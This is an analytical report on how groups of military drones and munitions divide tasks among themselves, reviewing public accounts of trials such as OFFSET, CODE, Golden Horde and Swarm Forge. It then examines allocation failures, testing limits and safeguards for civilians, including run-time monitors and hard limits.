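For routine missions, a cautious design would use the language model only to write the task list. The operator would review the list, and an auction would allocate the tasks. In the survey, the operator could see that the relay was due to end too early and correct it before takeoff. During the mission, the vehicles could reallocate the approved tasks without waiting for the language model, but the model would have to translate any new task and the operator would have to check it.

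## What have military trials and wars shown so far?

Armed forces and companies call almost any group of drones a swarm, whether or not the drones divide the work among themselves. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who picks the target, who decides which vehicle goes to it, and what the vehicles send each other in flight. Much of the public information comes from the companies that sell the systems, so the source of each claim also matters.

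### Coordination without negotiation

A strike can look like teamwork even when an operator has decided everything beforehand. In August 2026 Bloomberg described a demonstration on a Maryland farm by Auterion, which makes computers and software for drones. Five small quadcopters rose from a cornfield and formed a V, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the article. Their target was a working British tank from the Cold War. The operator watched the tank through the lead drone's camera, marked five different spots on the image, lifted a safety cover and pressed one button.

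From then on the drones steered themselves. Each kept its own patch of the image in view and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They flew the last 200 metres and hit the tank's side one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosives. RTVI, a Russian-language outlet that summarised the same article, also says the operator gave each drone its own part of the tank. The drones therefore had nothing to negotiate, and after the button press each could have finished its attack without receiving anything from the others.

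Some "swarm" software only keeps drones apart. Swarm Defense (2026), a Detroit company that grew out of a drone light-show business, says its software lets one operator control thousands of drones by adjusting their paths in real time to prevent collisions. This is called deconfliction, and the company does not mention drones dividing targets among themselves. Shephard Media's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom* reports that the Pentagon has ordered 4,000 of the company's one-way attack drones for at least $25 million. The first phase of the purchasing programme behind that order tested drones individually, so the order is not evidence that the swarm software works in combat.

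Deconfliction can also give each weapon a different target. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article reprinted in The Straits Times, cites Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, as an early example. When an aircraft or vehicle fires a salvo, the first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second the next, and so on. The order of priority allocates the targets, as bids would in an auction. But a fixed order cannot by itself send another missile to a target that the first one missed.

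Groups of Russia's V2U attack drones can reassign a target when one drone misses. According to The Straits Times, each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in the attack order. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the red drone's target. As described, this simple reallocation works by sight, so jamming would not stop it.

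The method can fail when a drone loses sight of the one ahead, because it may then move up a place in the queue and cause the drones behind it to move up too. Suppose the orange drone loses sight of the red one in smoke and treats it as gone. The orange drone goes for the first target and a yellow drone moves up to the second, so the first target gets two drones and the last gets none.

### A dispatcher for a mock town

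DARPA's OFFSET programme (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 flying and ground robots in cities. For the last experiment, in November 2021, contractors Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman brought their robots to a mock town at Fort Campbell. Printed markers on the buildings stood for things such as entrances, bombs and enemy fighters. A drone counted as disabled by a marked hazard had to fly back, land and wait for a mobile "medic" to revive it.

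In Raytheon's system, the commander chose what to investigate, and a central program called the dispatcher usually chose the vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how this worked for a common task, inspecting a building. The task required four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof. Unless the commander had named particular drones, the dispatcher picked the nearest free ones with the right equipment. Each drone planned its own route, and another could automatically replace it when its battery ran low. Raytheon's lead researcher also said, in C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment*, that once a user had asked for a building to be mapped, the system needed no further input to choose a vehicle.

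This is central planning with a greedy rule, and no vehicle made an offer to another. The vehicles reported their positions and condition over LTE, a mobile-phone standard, and the dispatcher passed the reports on.

Distance was an incomplete score for choosing a drone, because the nearest one could not always start work soonest. The drones were less than half a metre long, but their GPS could be wrong by up to 5 metres, so the team kept them 5 metres apart in the launch area. They still blocked each other on the way out and back. A blocked drone had to hover while it worked out another route, which drained a battery that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

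Northrop's robots used a mesh network, in which vehicles communicate directly and can relay each other's messages. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues built the system and describe it in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). The user gave high-level commands, and software broke these down into actions for individual robots. In the final experiment, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

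A fleet can have many more vehicles than one person directs, as in the OFFSET program. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports a combined total of more than 300 platforms for the two fleets. Raytheon's team had wanted at least 250 vehicles of its own and ended up with 183. Its operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones, according to C4ISRNET.

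OFFSET is nevertheless the best documented of the large trials, because the engineers published their problems as well as their successes. It shows that one person can direct well over 100 robots on a training ground, though not that the robots can agree among themselves who does what. (What this demands of the operator is a separate matter.)

### Aircraft and bombs that divided their targets

An earlier DARPA programme, CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), left more of the allocation to the vehicles. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in the Arizona desert with up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft. A human mission commander gave the aircraft objectives. They shared information, divided the objectives among themselves and looked for targets, some of which appeared only during the mission.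 They continued the mission after losing both GPS and contact with the commander.

In CODE's final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft flew with up to 14 virtual ones. According to DARPA (2019), an aircraft that lost contact previously went back to its last programmed mission, whereas a CODE team could adapt together to new targets and threats. The US Navy's aviation command took over the software after the demonstration.

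CODE comes closer than OFFSET to the auctions and consensus methods that researchers study, but DARPA's announcements do not name the allocation method or give success rates. The targets and air defences were virtual, and the real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of the aircraft DARPA intended the software for. Slower aircraft have more time to agree before the situation changes, so the tests may have made allocation easier than it would be in combat.

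Golden Horde, a US Air Force programme, tested task allocation on real weapons. Its engineers fitted guided bombs with radios, seekers that detect GPS jammers, and processors that let the bombs coordinate. Before a flight, mission planners loaded target priorities and a list of "plays", group behaviours that the bombs could start under set conditions. The bombs could choose among targets, but only by the planners' rules.

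In the first test, on 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two bombs, which established communication with each other and detected a jammer. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), the bombs determined from their rules that the jammer was not the most important target and together identified two that ranked higher. But technicians had loaded the wrong software, so the new guidance commands never reached the navigation system, and the bombs hit a fail-safe location instead.

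AFRL's commander, Brigadier General Heather Pringle, explained in Defense News' *US Air Force’s ‘Golden Horde’ swarming munitions program to get second chance* that the flight plan on the bombs could not accept updates from the processor that ran the autonomy software, so the bombs kept to their original course. The fault lay outside the allocation software, and a log of the bombs' messages would have shown a sensible choice of targets even though the bombs were flying elsewhere. The test met nine of its 13 objectives.

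The engineers corrected the fault, and on 19 February 2021 an F-16 released four bombs. AFRL (2021) reports that the bombs found a target that was not in the original plan, assigned themselves to several targets and struck at coordinated times. This is the clearest public case from the trials of weapons dividing targets among themselves.

The last test, on 25 May, used six bombs from two aircraft. AFRL (2021) reports that a ground station sent the bombs a new high-priority target in flight, so people could still change the mission after release. Two bombs timed their arrival at a single target, and another two timed theirs at separate targets.

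These accounts come from the laboratory that ran the programme, but it openly reported the first failure, which makes its reports of later successes more credible. Three flights are too few to show how often the method works. The Air Force had no plans to put the technology on this type of bomb. It cancelled the flights that would have combined the bombs with decoys, and the programme moved on to simulated weapons.

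### From the Florida test to Swarm Forge

In January 2026 the Pentagon announced Swarm Forge, a programme to test groups of cheap drones from many companies. An early demonstration took place that month at Camp Blanding, a National Guard base in Florida. Auterion (2026) claims that one operator used three armed drones to destroy three targets simultaneously. It says no company had done this before in a live-fire test with small, expendable drones. The operator set the objectives and authorised the attack, while Auterion's Nemyx software handled navigation, formation flight, deconfliction and the final approach.

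DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) gives another account, based on a Pentagon video and a defence official. Troops launched four drones, some carrying plastic explosive, towards a column of inflatable tanks. One drone acted as a "leader" and guided the other three, which probably explains Auterion's count. The official confirmed that one operator commanded the attack and that the drones shared a communication system. The official did not specify whether or how the drones had used AI when DefenseScoop asked.

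There is therefore good evidence that one person directed a nearly simultaneous strike, but the information the drones exchanged is not public. Lorenz Meier, Auterion's chief executive, says that Nemyx drones communicate to attack targets by priority, and that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. Neither account of the Florida test mentions a lost drone, so the test provides no evidence that this takeover feature works.

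Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* relies mainly on Auterion's press release, so it adds little independent evidence. It dates the test 13 January, as the release does, while DefenseScoop dates it 8 January. The trade magazine also reports that Nemyx controlled 20 drones in a US Army exercise in Hawaii and ten drones from three manufacturers in a demonstration in Munich. Both events show that the software can run a mixed or larger group, but not how it assigns tasks to the drones.

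In its Swarm Forge request, the Pentagon asked industry for methods by which vehicles allocate tasks without a central planner. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* lists the requirements. At least four drones must operate at the same time, software agents should assign roles among the vehicles, and control should be decentralised so that losing one vehicle does not stop the rest. The operator should have little to do, but the drones must remain under "meaningful human command".

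*DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 25 companies, chosen from 133 submissions, would demonstrate their systems or observe at Camp Blanding from 22 to 26 June. The fullest public account of the event comes from an unnamed defence official, who told Bloomberg that Auterion did well but no company could do everything the Pentagon needed, so the Pentagon now hopes to combine several companies' products.

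The drones could find and attack a target by themselves, but a human commander had to confirm the choice. In one scenario they had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, and some proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations. The commanders refused. The official thought the mistake came from the drones' earlier training with white Toyota pickups in a desert. This was an error in recognition rather than allocation, but a team that accepted such a target would then have allocated drones to it.

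A third round was due in September 2026, with the harder task of launching several drones from one launcher. InternetUA names Auterion, Anduril, Lockheed Martin and Palantir among the participants. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the results.

One participant, Lockheed Martin (2026), says it demonstrated a defensive swarm in a related test at a US Army event. When a radar detected hostile drones, a truck released the defenders, and a control module calculated where they should form a three-dimensional "wall" and gave each its task. The module recalculated the formation as the attackers moved or split up. The company says the wall remained effective when two drones temporarily lost their connection. An operator could then switch the defenders to a mode that locked on to individual attackers. The company reports a lock but no interception.

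Even less is known about how tasks were allocated in two other US tests in autumn 2026. On 26 October several semi-autonomous combat aircraft flew in formation and practised air combat with software from Shield AI, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*. The company did not say how many aircraft took part. On 12 November a ground robot at the Grafenwoehr range in Germany launched 18 drones, which made what the US Army called an autonomous attack on a practice target. Channel 24's *Американський наземний робот запустив рій із 18 дронів-камікадзе* notes that the Army did not disclose how the operator and the software divided the work. An attack by 18 drones could involve an auction, a fixed plan like Brimstone's, or an operator who marks 18 aim points.

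### Gaza, Ukraine and Russia

Combat is a harder test than a training range, but outsiders learn less about it. In 2021 Israel used what The Straits Times calls the first combat drone swarm to track down Hamas groups that were firing rockets from Gaza. It is unclear how the drones communicated. They might have divided the search among themselves, or people might have assigned each drone an area, so the case is not evidence of negotiation.

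In Ukraine, drones using Sine Engineering's Pasika system fly themselves to a chosen area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until someone orders them to strike targets that the operator has identified. A Ukrainian National Guard operator said that Pasika had been very effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for drones flown one at a time. This assessment comes from a user rather than the manufacturer, but it does not address how Pasika matches drones to targets.

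According to *Drone Swarms Go to War*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, software from Swarmer, another supplier to Ukraine, works out when each bomber drone should act from its distance to the target, its remaining battery and its munitions. It does this only after the operator has set the zone in which the drones search, marked targets in the video from a reconnaissance drone and ordered the strike. These details support a narrower claim than the summary's opening, which describes drones that "decide among themselves which will attack first and when".

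A vehicle in an auction would compute a score from these same factors. But a typical mission has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers, so the software only has to decide the order of two aircraft. The software also affects how much force the bombers use, because they keep attacking until they detect that they have destroyed the target. The operator can abort the mission but can transmit to the drones only once a minute.

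The claim is accurate if "decide" means that software sets the order of attack, but it could mislead readers into thinking that the drones choose whom to attack. It is not publicly known whether the bombers exchange bids, follow the same rule separately or get their turns from one computer. A Ukrainian officer said that his unit had used the system more than 100 times, which is good evidence of regular use but not of how the software works.

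The largest number comes from Fink and Westlake (2026), who acknowledge that they develop such systems. They write in *NATO Drones* that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. They describe software that helps find the best-placed drone by location, payload and chance of survival, while the operator confirms the target. They do not say how many missions involved more than one drone. The Straits Times dates the first reported success of a Swarmer mini-swarm to September 2025, so many earlier missions may have used the software on single drones.

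Auterion's record in Ukraine calls for the same caution. Meier claims that drones with his company's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes, but a representative of the Ukrainian armed forces would not comment. In spring 2026, The Straits Times said that Nemyx's ability to replace a lost drone might already be in use there. Bloomberg later reported that Auterion's drones in Ukraine were operating autonomously but alone. This may change, because Auterion and the Ukrainian firm Airlogix plan to supply thousands of drones that can run Nemyx, according to company statements reported by Rozouvan in *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability*.

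Russia's state arms company Rostec made a similar claim in April 2026. According to Infostart, a Hungarian site that relayed a report by the Russian state agency TASS, the first drone to detect a target sends the data to the others. After a human operator confirms the target, the system assigns tasks to the drones and sets the order in which they hit. One soldier can supposedly control ten munitions. Rostec reported tests on a range but gave no date for combat use. No independent account supports the claim.

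### Why most swarms are still small

Swarmer says its software can manage up to 690 drones. The company has successfully tested it with 25 and was preparing a test with 100, while a typical mission uses three. The Straits Times reports that some Ukrainian analysts expect mature swarms of even tens of drones to be two or three years away, mainly because larger mesh networks are hard to build.

A mesh can keep a drone connected when it cannot reach its operator directly, but relaying takes up radio time. If each drone sends one update a second and every other drone repeats it once to make sure all receive it, ten drones make 100 transmissions a second and 100 drones make 10,000. Engineers can reduce the load by choosing which drones relay which messages, but those choices go out of date as the drones move. Jamming adds to the load because drones have to repeat messages that did not get through.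 Allocating tasks without an auctioneer adds many more messages, as the Australian simulation showed.

A central mast avoids the relaying, but in Raytheon's part of OFFSET each vehicle needed a clear line of sight to the mast, and buildings and trees got in the way. Two neighbouring robots could communicate only if both had a connection to the mast, which increased the risk of collision. Taranta and colleagues, who worked for the rival contractor, make this point but attribute it to the Raytheon team's own publication. Northrop's 174 vehicles suggest that a mesh can serve a large group on a training ground, but they do not show that it would work on a front line with heavy jamming.

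An employee of another Swarm Forge company confirmed that the radio links were difficult to get right. The defence official who described the June event said it was also hard to give attack drones enough computing power for AI. Launching is a problem too, as the blocked drones at Fort Campbell showed.

Armed forces can launch large numbers of drones without the drones dividing tasks among themselves. On 13 March 2026, Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front. The Straits Times says only that swarms may have played a role. Officers could instead have divided the targets beforehand among several hundred pilots, each flying one drone.

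### Who decided what

Observers can film a launch and a hit, but not the allocation, which happens in software. Only AFRL and the OFFSET engineers have published enough for outsiders to follow how a task reached a particular vehicle, and they were describing their own systems. For most of the other systems, the table's crucial entry on what the vehicles exchanged is missing or vague.

| System | Who picks the target | Who assigns the vehicle | What the vehicles exchange in flight | Who says so |
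|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brimstone | Order of priority | Place in the salvo | Nothing reported | The Straits Times |
| V2U | Order of priority | Wing colour; the next drone takes over after a miss | Nothing reported; they watch each other | The Straits Times |
| Auterion, Maryland | Operator | Operator | Nothing needed after the order to attack | InternetUA and RTVI, from Bloomberg |
| OFFSET, Raytheon | Commander names a building to inspect | Dispatcher, or the commander | Position and condition, through the dispatcher | Brown and Adams |
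| OFFSET, Northrop | User gives a high-level command | Software | Messages over a mesh; contents not specified | Taranta and colleagues, its builders |
| Lockheed Martin's defensive swarm | Radar detects attackers; operator switches to interception | Control module | Not disclosed | Lockheed Martin, its maker |
| CODE | Commander sets objectives; aircraft find some targets | The aircraft | Shared information; format not disclosed | DARPA, its sponsor |
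| Golden Horde | Bombs, by planners' rules; a ground station in the last test | The bombs | Data for choosing targets and timing | AFRL, which ran it |
| Swarmer | Operator | Software orders the bombers' attacks | Not disclosed | *Drone Swarms Go to War*, from the Wall Street Journal |
| Pasika | Operator | Not disclosed | Radio messages; contents not disclosed | The Straits Times |
| Rostec's system | A drone detects, operator confirms | The system | Target data | Infostart, from Rostec via TASS |
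| Auterion, Florida | Operator | Operator sets objectives; a "leader" drone guides the others | Not disclosed | Auterion; DefenseScoop, partly from an official |
| Swarm Forge, June 2026 | Drones propose, commander confirms | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | InternetUA, from an unnamed official |
| Israel in Gaza, 2021 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unclear | The Straits Times |
| Shield AI formation flight | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | UA.News, from the company |
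| Grafenwoehr test | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Channel 24, from the US Army |

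## How does task allocation fail, and can it be tested?

Vehicles can fly perfectly and still do the wrong work, because allocation depends on their records of tasks, claims and each other's positions. In a survey, an error in these records means wasted fuel or a missing photograph, but in an attack it can kill people nobody meant to harm.

### Records that disagree or go out of date

Task allocation fails when two vehicles do a task meant for one, or when no vehicle does it. A network partition or confusion over names can cause either failure. *A Comparison of Tactical Ballistic Missile Defense Engagement Coordination Schemes* (Moskowitz, Gassler and Paulhamus, 2002) simulates ships that divide incoming missiles among themselves. Suppose two missiles fly close together, and one ship labels them A and B while another labels them B and A. The ships agree that the first will fire at A and the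 second at B. Both then fire at the same missile and neither fires at the other missile, although their records match exactly. The most advanced method in the simulation reduces this risk by assigning closely spaced missiles to one ship when possible.

Two survey aircraft with slightly different coordinates for the same ruin would photograph it twice. In an attack, the same error could send a second weapon, causing an explosion that nobody weighed against the risk to people nearby, possibly while rescuers are at work. If no vehicle carries out a planned attack, soldiers may advance on a position they believe the team has destroyed. If the aircraft watching a road for civilians fails and no other replaces it, the attackers get no warning that civilians are approaching.

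A record can also become outdated after a vehicle sends it but before another acts on it. A boat travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 1.7 km in two minutes, so a survey aircraft with a two-minute-old position may photograph empty water. An armed aircraft may find a different boat there and attack it. CBBA's timestamps do not prevent this because they apply to the vehicles' claims, not the target's movements. A safer design gives each sighting an expiry time, after which a vehicle must look again before it acts.

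Vehicles keep reassigning a task when their bids for it are nearly equal. If aircraft A bids 8.1 and aircraft B bids 8.0, a gust of wind can reverse the order, and the next gust can reverse it again. The aircraft keep turning around, which delays the photograph they were sent to take. In an attack, each handover may bring in a vehicle that has watched the target for less time and is less likely to notice that a civilian has arrived. Designers can require a challenger to beat the current holder by a clear margin. Moskowitz and colleagues describe another remedy, which is to freeze an assignment once too little time remains for a change to reach every ship. Vehicles still need a way to cancel a frozen assignment, because it cannot respond to new information.

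Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured how often lost messages cause such failures. Four simulated robots stood still while they divided ten sites among themselves. An allocation was complete if every site was on exactly one robot's route, and stable if it then stayed the same through repeated checks. Each method had 100 attempts under each condition, with at most 500 rounds of messages per attempt.

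| Method | How the robots settle the allocation | Complete / stable, no loss | Complete / stable, half of messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | CBBA, adapted to messages that arrive at different times | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| PI | They compare how much each site adds to a route | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| DGA | Each robot improves plans for the whole team by trial and error and shares them | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |
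| HIPC | Each robot predicts its teammates' plans, then compares claims | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| DMCHBA | Each robot runs the Hungarian method on the same data | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

The two perfect results are less impressive than they look. Every robot knew all the positions from the start, so DMCHBA needed no allocation messages, and none could be lost. HIPC probably benefited from the same shared knowledge.

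In a separate set of simulations, the robots moved and had to learn which sites their teammates had finished. Robots using HIPC made about 1.4 repeat visits per ten-site mission, and those using DMCHBA made 1.7, averaged over 24 kinds and degrees of poor communication. If the sites were targets, there would be more than one repeated strike per mission on average.

### Wrong scores and missed cancellations

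Extra vehicles do not protect against a wrong score if they all use the same formula. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021), which describes an Australian team's robots for DARPA's underground robotics challenge, calls tuning task rewards a challenging problem. Dunkel (2002), in *Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, simulated flying weapons that look for targets themselves. He first chose poor measures to optimise, so the results did not show the behaviour he expected and he had to change the experiments.

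A scoring rule that works well for one mission may work badly for the next. Gillen (2001), in *Cooperative Behavior Schemes for Improving the Effectiveness of Autonomous Wide Area Search*, found that the best weights for wide area search munitions were very sensitive to battlefield conditions. Other settings, such as bundle length, have the same weakness. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) reports that losing a quarter of the messages changed which bundle lengths kept total travel lowest under two methods.

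A survey team with a wrong score wastes effort. If an armed team's score includes a target's military value but leaves out the people nearby, its vehicles could agree on a very harmful attack without any conflicting bids.

Cancellations depend on messages too. Suppose a transmitter sends a commander's cancellation three times to 20 vehicles, and each vehicle has a 25% chance of missing each copy. If the losses are independent, a given vehicle has a 1.6% chance of missing all three copies, but the chance that at least one of the 20 misses all three is 27%. Jamming makes this worse because it tends to block all three copies together.

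A vehicle that doesn't know its task has been cancelled takes a needless photograph in a survey, but in an attack it strikes a target that the commander has decided to spare. It can also revive the attack by offering it to teammates, who may bid for it as a new task if they have deleted the original from their lists. Vehicles should therefore keep cancelled tasks on their lists, marked as cancelled. A stricter design lets permission to attack lapse unless someone renews it. A vehicle that receives no renewal then stops its attack, although jamming would also stop attacks that the commander still wants.

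### Agreement on the wrong target

CBBA can guarantee that no two vehicles hold the same task, but not that the task itself is right. If one vehicle mistakes an ambulance for a missile launcher and adds it to the task list, the team can still allocate the attack correctly, choosing the best-placed attacker, avoiding duplicate assignments and finding a replacement when that attacker fails.

Sharing a detection can make vehicles more confident in such a mistake. Suppose one in ten objects of a certain shape is a launcher, and a vehicle's sensor reports "launcher" for 80% of launchers and 10% of other objects. Among 100 objects, it flags 8 of the 10 launchers and 9 of the 90 others, so a report is correct 8 times out of 17, or 47% of the time. Now suppose two teammates repeat the report. A vehicle that treats the three messages as independent observations will calculate a 98% probability that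 the object is a launcher, although only one vehicle has seen it. Each report should identify the original observation so that receivers count it only once.

A second observation can correct the error if it is independent of the first. When two vehicles make mistakes independently and both report a launcher, they are right 88% of the time. But if both use the same recognition software and see the object from the same side, the second may repeat the first one's mistake, and the probability that they are right stays near 47%. Different viewing angles, different types of sensor and separately trained software make shared mistakes less likely.

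If they wait for two matching reports, the two vehicles would agree on only 64% of the real launchers, compared with 80% for one vehicle alone. Simulations at the US Air Force Institute of Technology showed a similar trade-off. Gillen reports that cooperation in attacking could not by itself make up for a higher rate of attacks on false targets. Dunkel added a scheme in which the munitions also classified objects together, which significantly reduced attacks on false targets. This scheme killed fewer real targets than the others when false attacks were rare, but did better than them as false attacks became more common. Gozaydin (2003), in *Analysis of Cooperative Behavior for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, found that cooperation significantly reduced both attacks on false targets and kills of real ones.

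### When one member sends false bids

Many allocation methods assume that vehicles report truthfully. *Hierarchically Decentralized Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation System* (2024), which uses MURDOCH's auctions, says that the sensors are noisy, "but the robots are honest". A vehicle can break this assumption if an enemy takes control of it or if its fuel gauge is faulty. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) describes tests with real robots, some of which the researchers had programmed to misbehave. Others failed without being programmed to, for instance by getting stuck because of low-quality obstacle sensors or wheel motors.

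Auctions are sensitive to false bids because the best bid wins, with no averaging. In a sequential auction like the one in *Auction algorithm sensitivity for multi-robot task allocation* (2023), one false bid can decide a round and change the bids in later rounds.

In the four-aircraft survey, one wrong score can make the allocation much worse. Aircraft D's true score for the northern site is 2. If a fault changes this to 20, D gets the site, and the best remaining assignment is A to the centre, C to the south and B to the relay. The true total falls from 29 to 18, although the other fifteen scores are correct.

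Authentication lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it on the way. A common type of digital signature adds 64 bytes, which may be several times the length of the bid, and someone must distribute and protect the keys. Authentication keeps outsiders from submitting bids, but a faulty or captured vehicle with a valid key can still submit them.

Teammates can also cross-check a bid by comparing the claimed distance with the bidder's observed position, but they can't easily check another aircraft's fuel. Checks take time, and a strict check will sometimes exclude a healthy vehicle.

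Fault-tolerant agreement makes the healthy members accept the same version of each message even if some members send conflicting ones. The standard methods need at least four members to tolerate one faulty one, and they need more radio time. *Asynchronous BFT Consensus Made Wireless* (2025) describes a procedure in which one member broadcasts a proposal and all members then broadcast votes in two phases. With ten vehicles, this takes 21 transmissions for one bid and 210 for ten bids, compared with ten transmissions for all ten bids in a plain auction.

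The network also needs enough links to tolerate faulty vehicles. *Resilient Distributed Averaging* (2021) gives a method for vehicles that communicate only with neighbours. To tolerate one faulty neighbour, every vehicle that cannot hear the whole team directly needs links to at least three others. If vehicles A, B and C are linked in a line, A has only one link and cannot check what B passes on from C.

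Removing a faulty member also takes time. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) tested 8 to 24 real robots and checked for misbehaviour every two and a half minutes, an interval chosen to speed up the experiment. A drone flying at 50 km/h covers about 2 km in that time.

None of these agreement methods can correct a false bid. If D sends the same wrong score to everyone, the healthy vehicles will agree on it.

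### Too many cases to test

Cheney and King (2020), in *Development, Test, and Evaluation of Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems*, give three reasons why cooperative vehicles are hard to test: complex designs, "infinite test spaces" and a lack of measures suited to autonomy. The number of possible cases grows quickly. If any vehicle can take any number of tasks, *n* vehicles can divide *m* tasks in *n*^*m* ways, and more if the order of the tasks matters. When every vehicle broadcasts once to all the others, any of the *n*(*n* − 1) message copies may also be lost.

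| Vehicles and tasks | Ways to divide the tasks | Ways including order | Patterns of message loss in one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 256 | 840 | 4,096 |
| 10 and 10 | 10 billion | 335 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |
| 20 and 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹⁴ |

If messages can be late as well as on time or lost, the number of possible delivery patterns for four vehicles in one round rises from 4,096 to 531,441. Even without delays, four vehicles have about 1.3 × 10³⁶ possible patterns over ten rounds.

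Testers don't need to run every case, because many have the same result, but a sample can miss rare failures. In the Australian simulation of contract nets, one variant let agents repeat earlier stages of an auction if the first attempt failed. Its auctions lasted 3.24 time steps on average and about 0.1% took more than ten, but the longest took 188, according to Noack and colleagues. A tester who ran 100 auctions would have about a 90% chance of seeing none longer than ten steps.

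To be 95% confident that fewer than one mission in 1,000 fails, testers need about 3,000 missions in a row without a failure. Even then, the result applies only to conditions like those in the tests.

### What each method can establish

Simulation is the only practical way to run so many missions. Lott and Honary ran 112,500 in their main experiment and used the same layouts for every method, so they could compare failure rates fairly. In Williams and Scharre's *Autonomous Systems*, a NATO volume, Andreas Tolk recommends simulations with software agents because the same algorithm can often control both the agent and the real vehicle. But a simulation contains only the faults and surroundings its designers thought to include. In Lott and Honary's simulation, for example, collision warnings always arrived, however many other messages were lost.

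Field trials can reveal faults that no one put into a model, such as the wrong software on the Golden Horde bombs. They are usually too expensive to repeat thousands of times, so they provide little evidence about rare failures. A successful trial shows that a system worked on a certain day, with certain vehicles, terrain and jamming, but not that the team would handle an enemy who has learned from the trial.

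Formal verification uses mathematics or an exhaustive computer search to check every case within a model. *An Alloy Verification Model for Consensus-Based Auction Protocols* (Mirzaei and Esposito, 2014) expresses the rules of auctions like CBBA in a language called Alloy. The software turns the rules into a logic problem and searches for sequences of messages in which the agents fail to reach a conflict-free allocation. It found such sequences under certain combinations of bidding rules. Agreement can also fail if agents bid again for tasks they have already lost.

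An ordinary test might never have found those sequences. But the search can take exponentially longer as the model grows, so users limit the model's size, and a result for three vehicles may not hold for twenty. The result also applies only to the model, so an error in translating the rules into the vehicles' software could bring the conflict back. A proof about bids also can't show whether the vehicles have correctly identified an object as a tank.

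A run-time monitor is a small, separate program that checks the vehicle during the mission. Before an attack, it might check that the vehicle still holds the task, that its permission has not expired and that the aim point is outside every protected area. The monitor works even in situations the testers did not anticipate, as long as the rule covers them and the data are correct. It also needs a safe alternative if a check fails. An aircraft can circle while it waits for new information, but a bomb cannot wait once it has been released.

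A sensible programme would use formal verification for the bidding rules, simulation to estimate failure rates, field trials to check the simulation, and monitors for the most important rules. A vehicle that learns during the mission needs particular caution, because its behaviour may no longer match what the testers saw.

### Hard limits and penalties

Designers can build a safety rule into allocation as a penalty, which lowers an allocation's score, or as a hard limit, which rules the allocation out. Suppose a target is worth 100 points, and an attack near a hospital carries a penalty of 60. The attack still scores 40, so the team will prefer it to a safer attack worth 30. If someone later doubles the target's value, the score rises to 140, and the unchanged penalty deters the attack even less. A larger penalty only raises the target value at which the team will attack near the hospital.

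Penalties are suitable for fuel and travel time, since a team should accept a slightly longer flight for a much better photograph. Protected places need hard limits, because no number of points should justify attacking them. This matters most for learned policies, because penalties during training make a forbidden choice less likely but do not rule it out. The vehicle therefore needs a separate filter that blocks such choices.

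Engineers already use hard limits for other purposes. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) allows only one weapon per target, and *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) describes a version of CBBA that must assign every critical task. Such limits can conflict, for example when the only route to a critical task crosses a forbidden area, so the designers must decide beforehand which one takes priority. When the forbidden area protects civilians, the team should leave the task undone and report it.

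Some hard limits are also easier to enforce than others when vehicles lose communication. A vehicle with a stored map can still check whether an aim point is inside a hospital's boundary. But to enforce a limit of one weapon per target, it must know whether other vehicles are attacking the same target. If the team splits into two groups that can't communicate, the team may send two weapons even though each group obeys the limit.

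The map may be wrong, too. A hard limit does not protect an aid station that opened in a tent yesterday, and a limit on the aim point does not guarantee where the weapon lands. It is also difficult to set a boundary that reflects whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive. In *Military Autonomous & Robotic Systems*, Edwards, a Royal Air Force officer, considers such judgements extremely difficult to make with algorithms alone, but thinks that programmers and lawyers could develop criteria that are stricter than present practice.

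### Why a team may be safer than one vehicle

A lone vehicle can also mistake an ambulance for a launcher, and it has no teammate to catch the error. With the sensor from the earlier example, one vehicle flags 80% of launchers and 10% of other objects. If three vehicles look independently and at least two must flag an object before the team does, the team flags about 90% of launchers and fewer than 3% of other objects.

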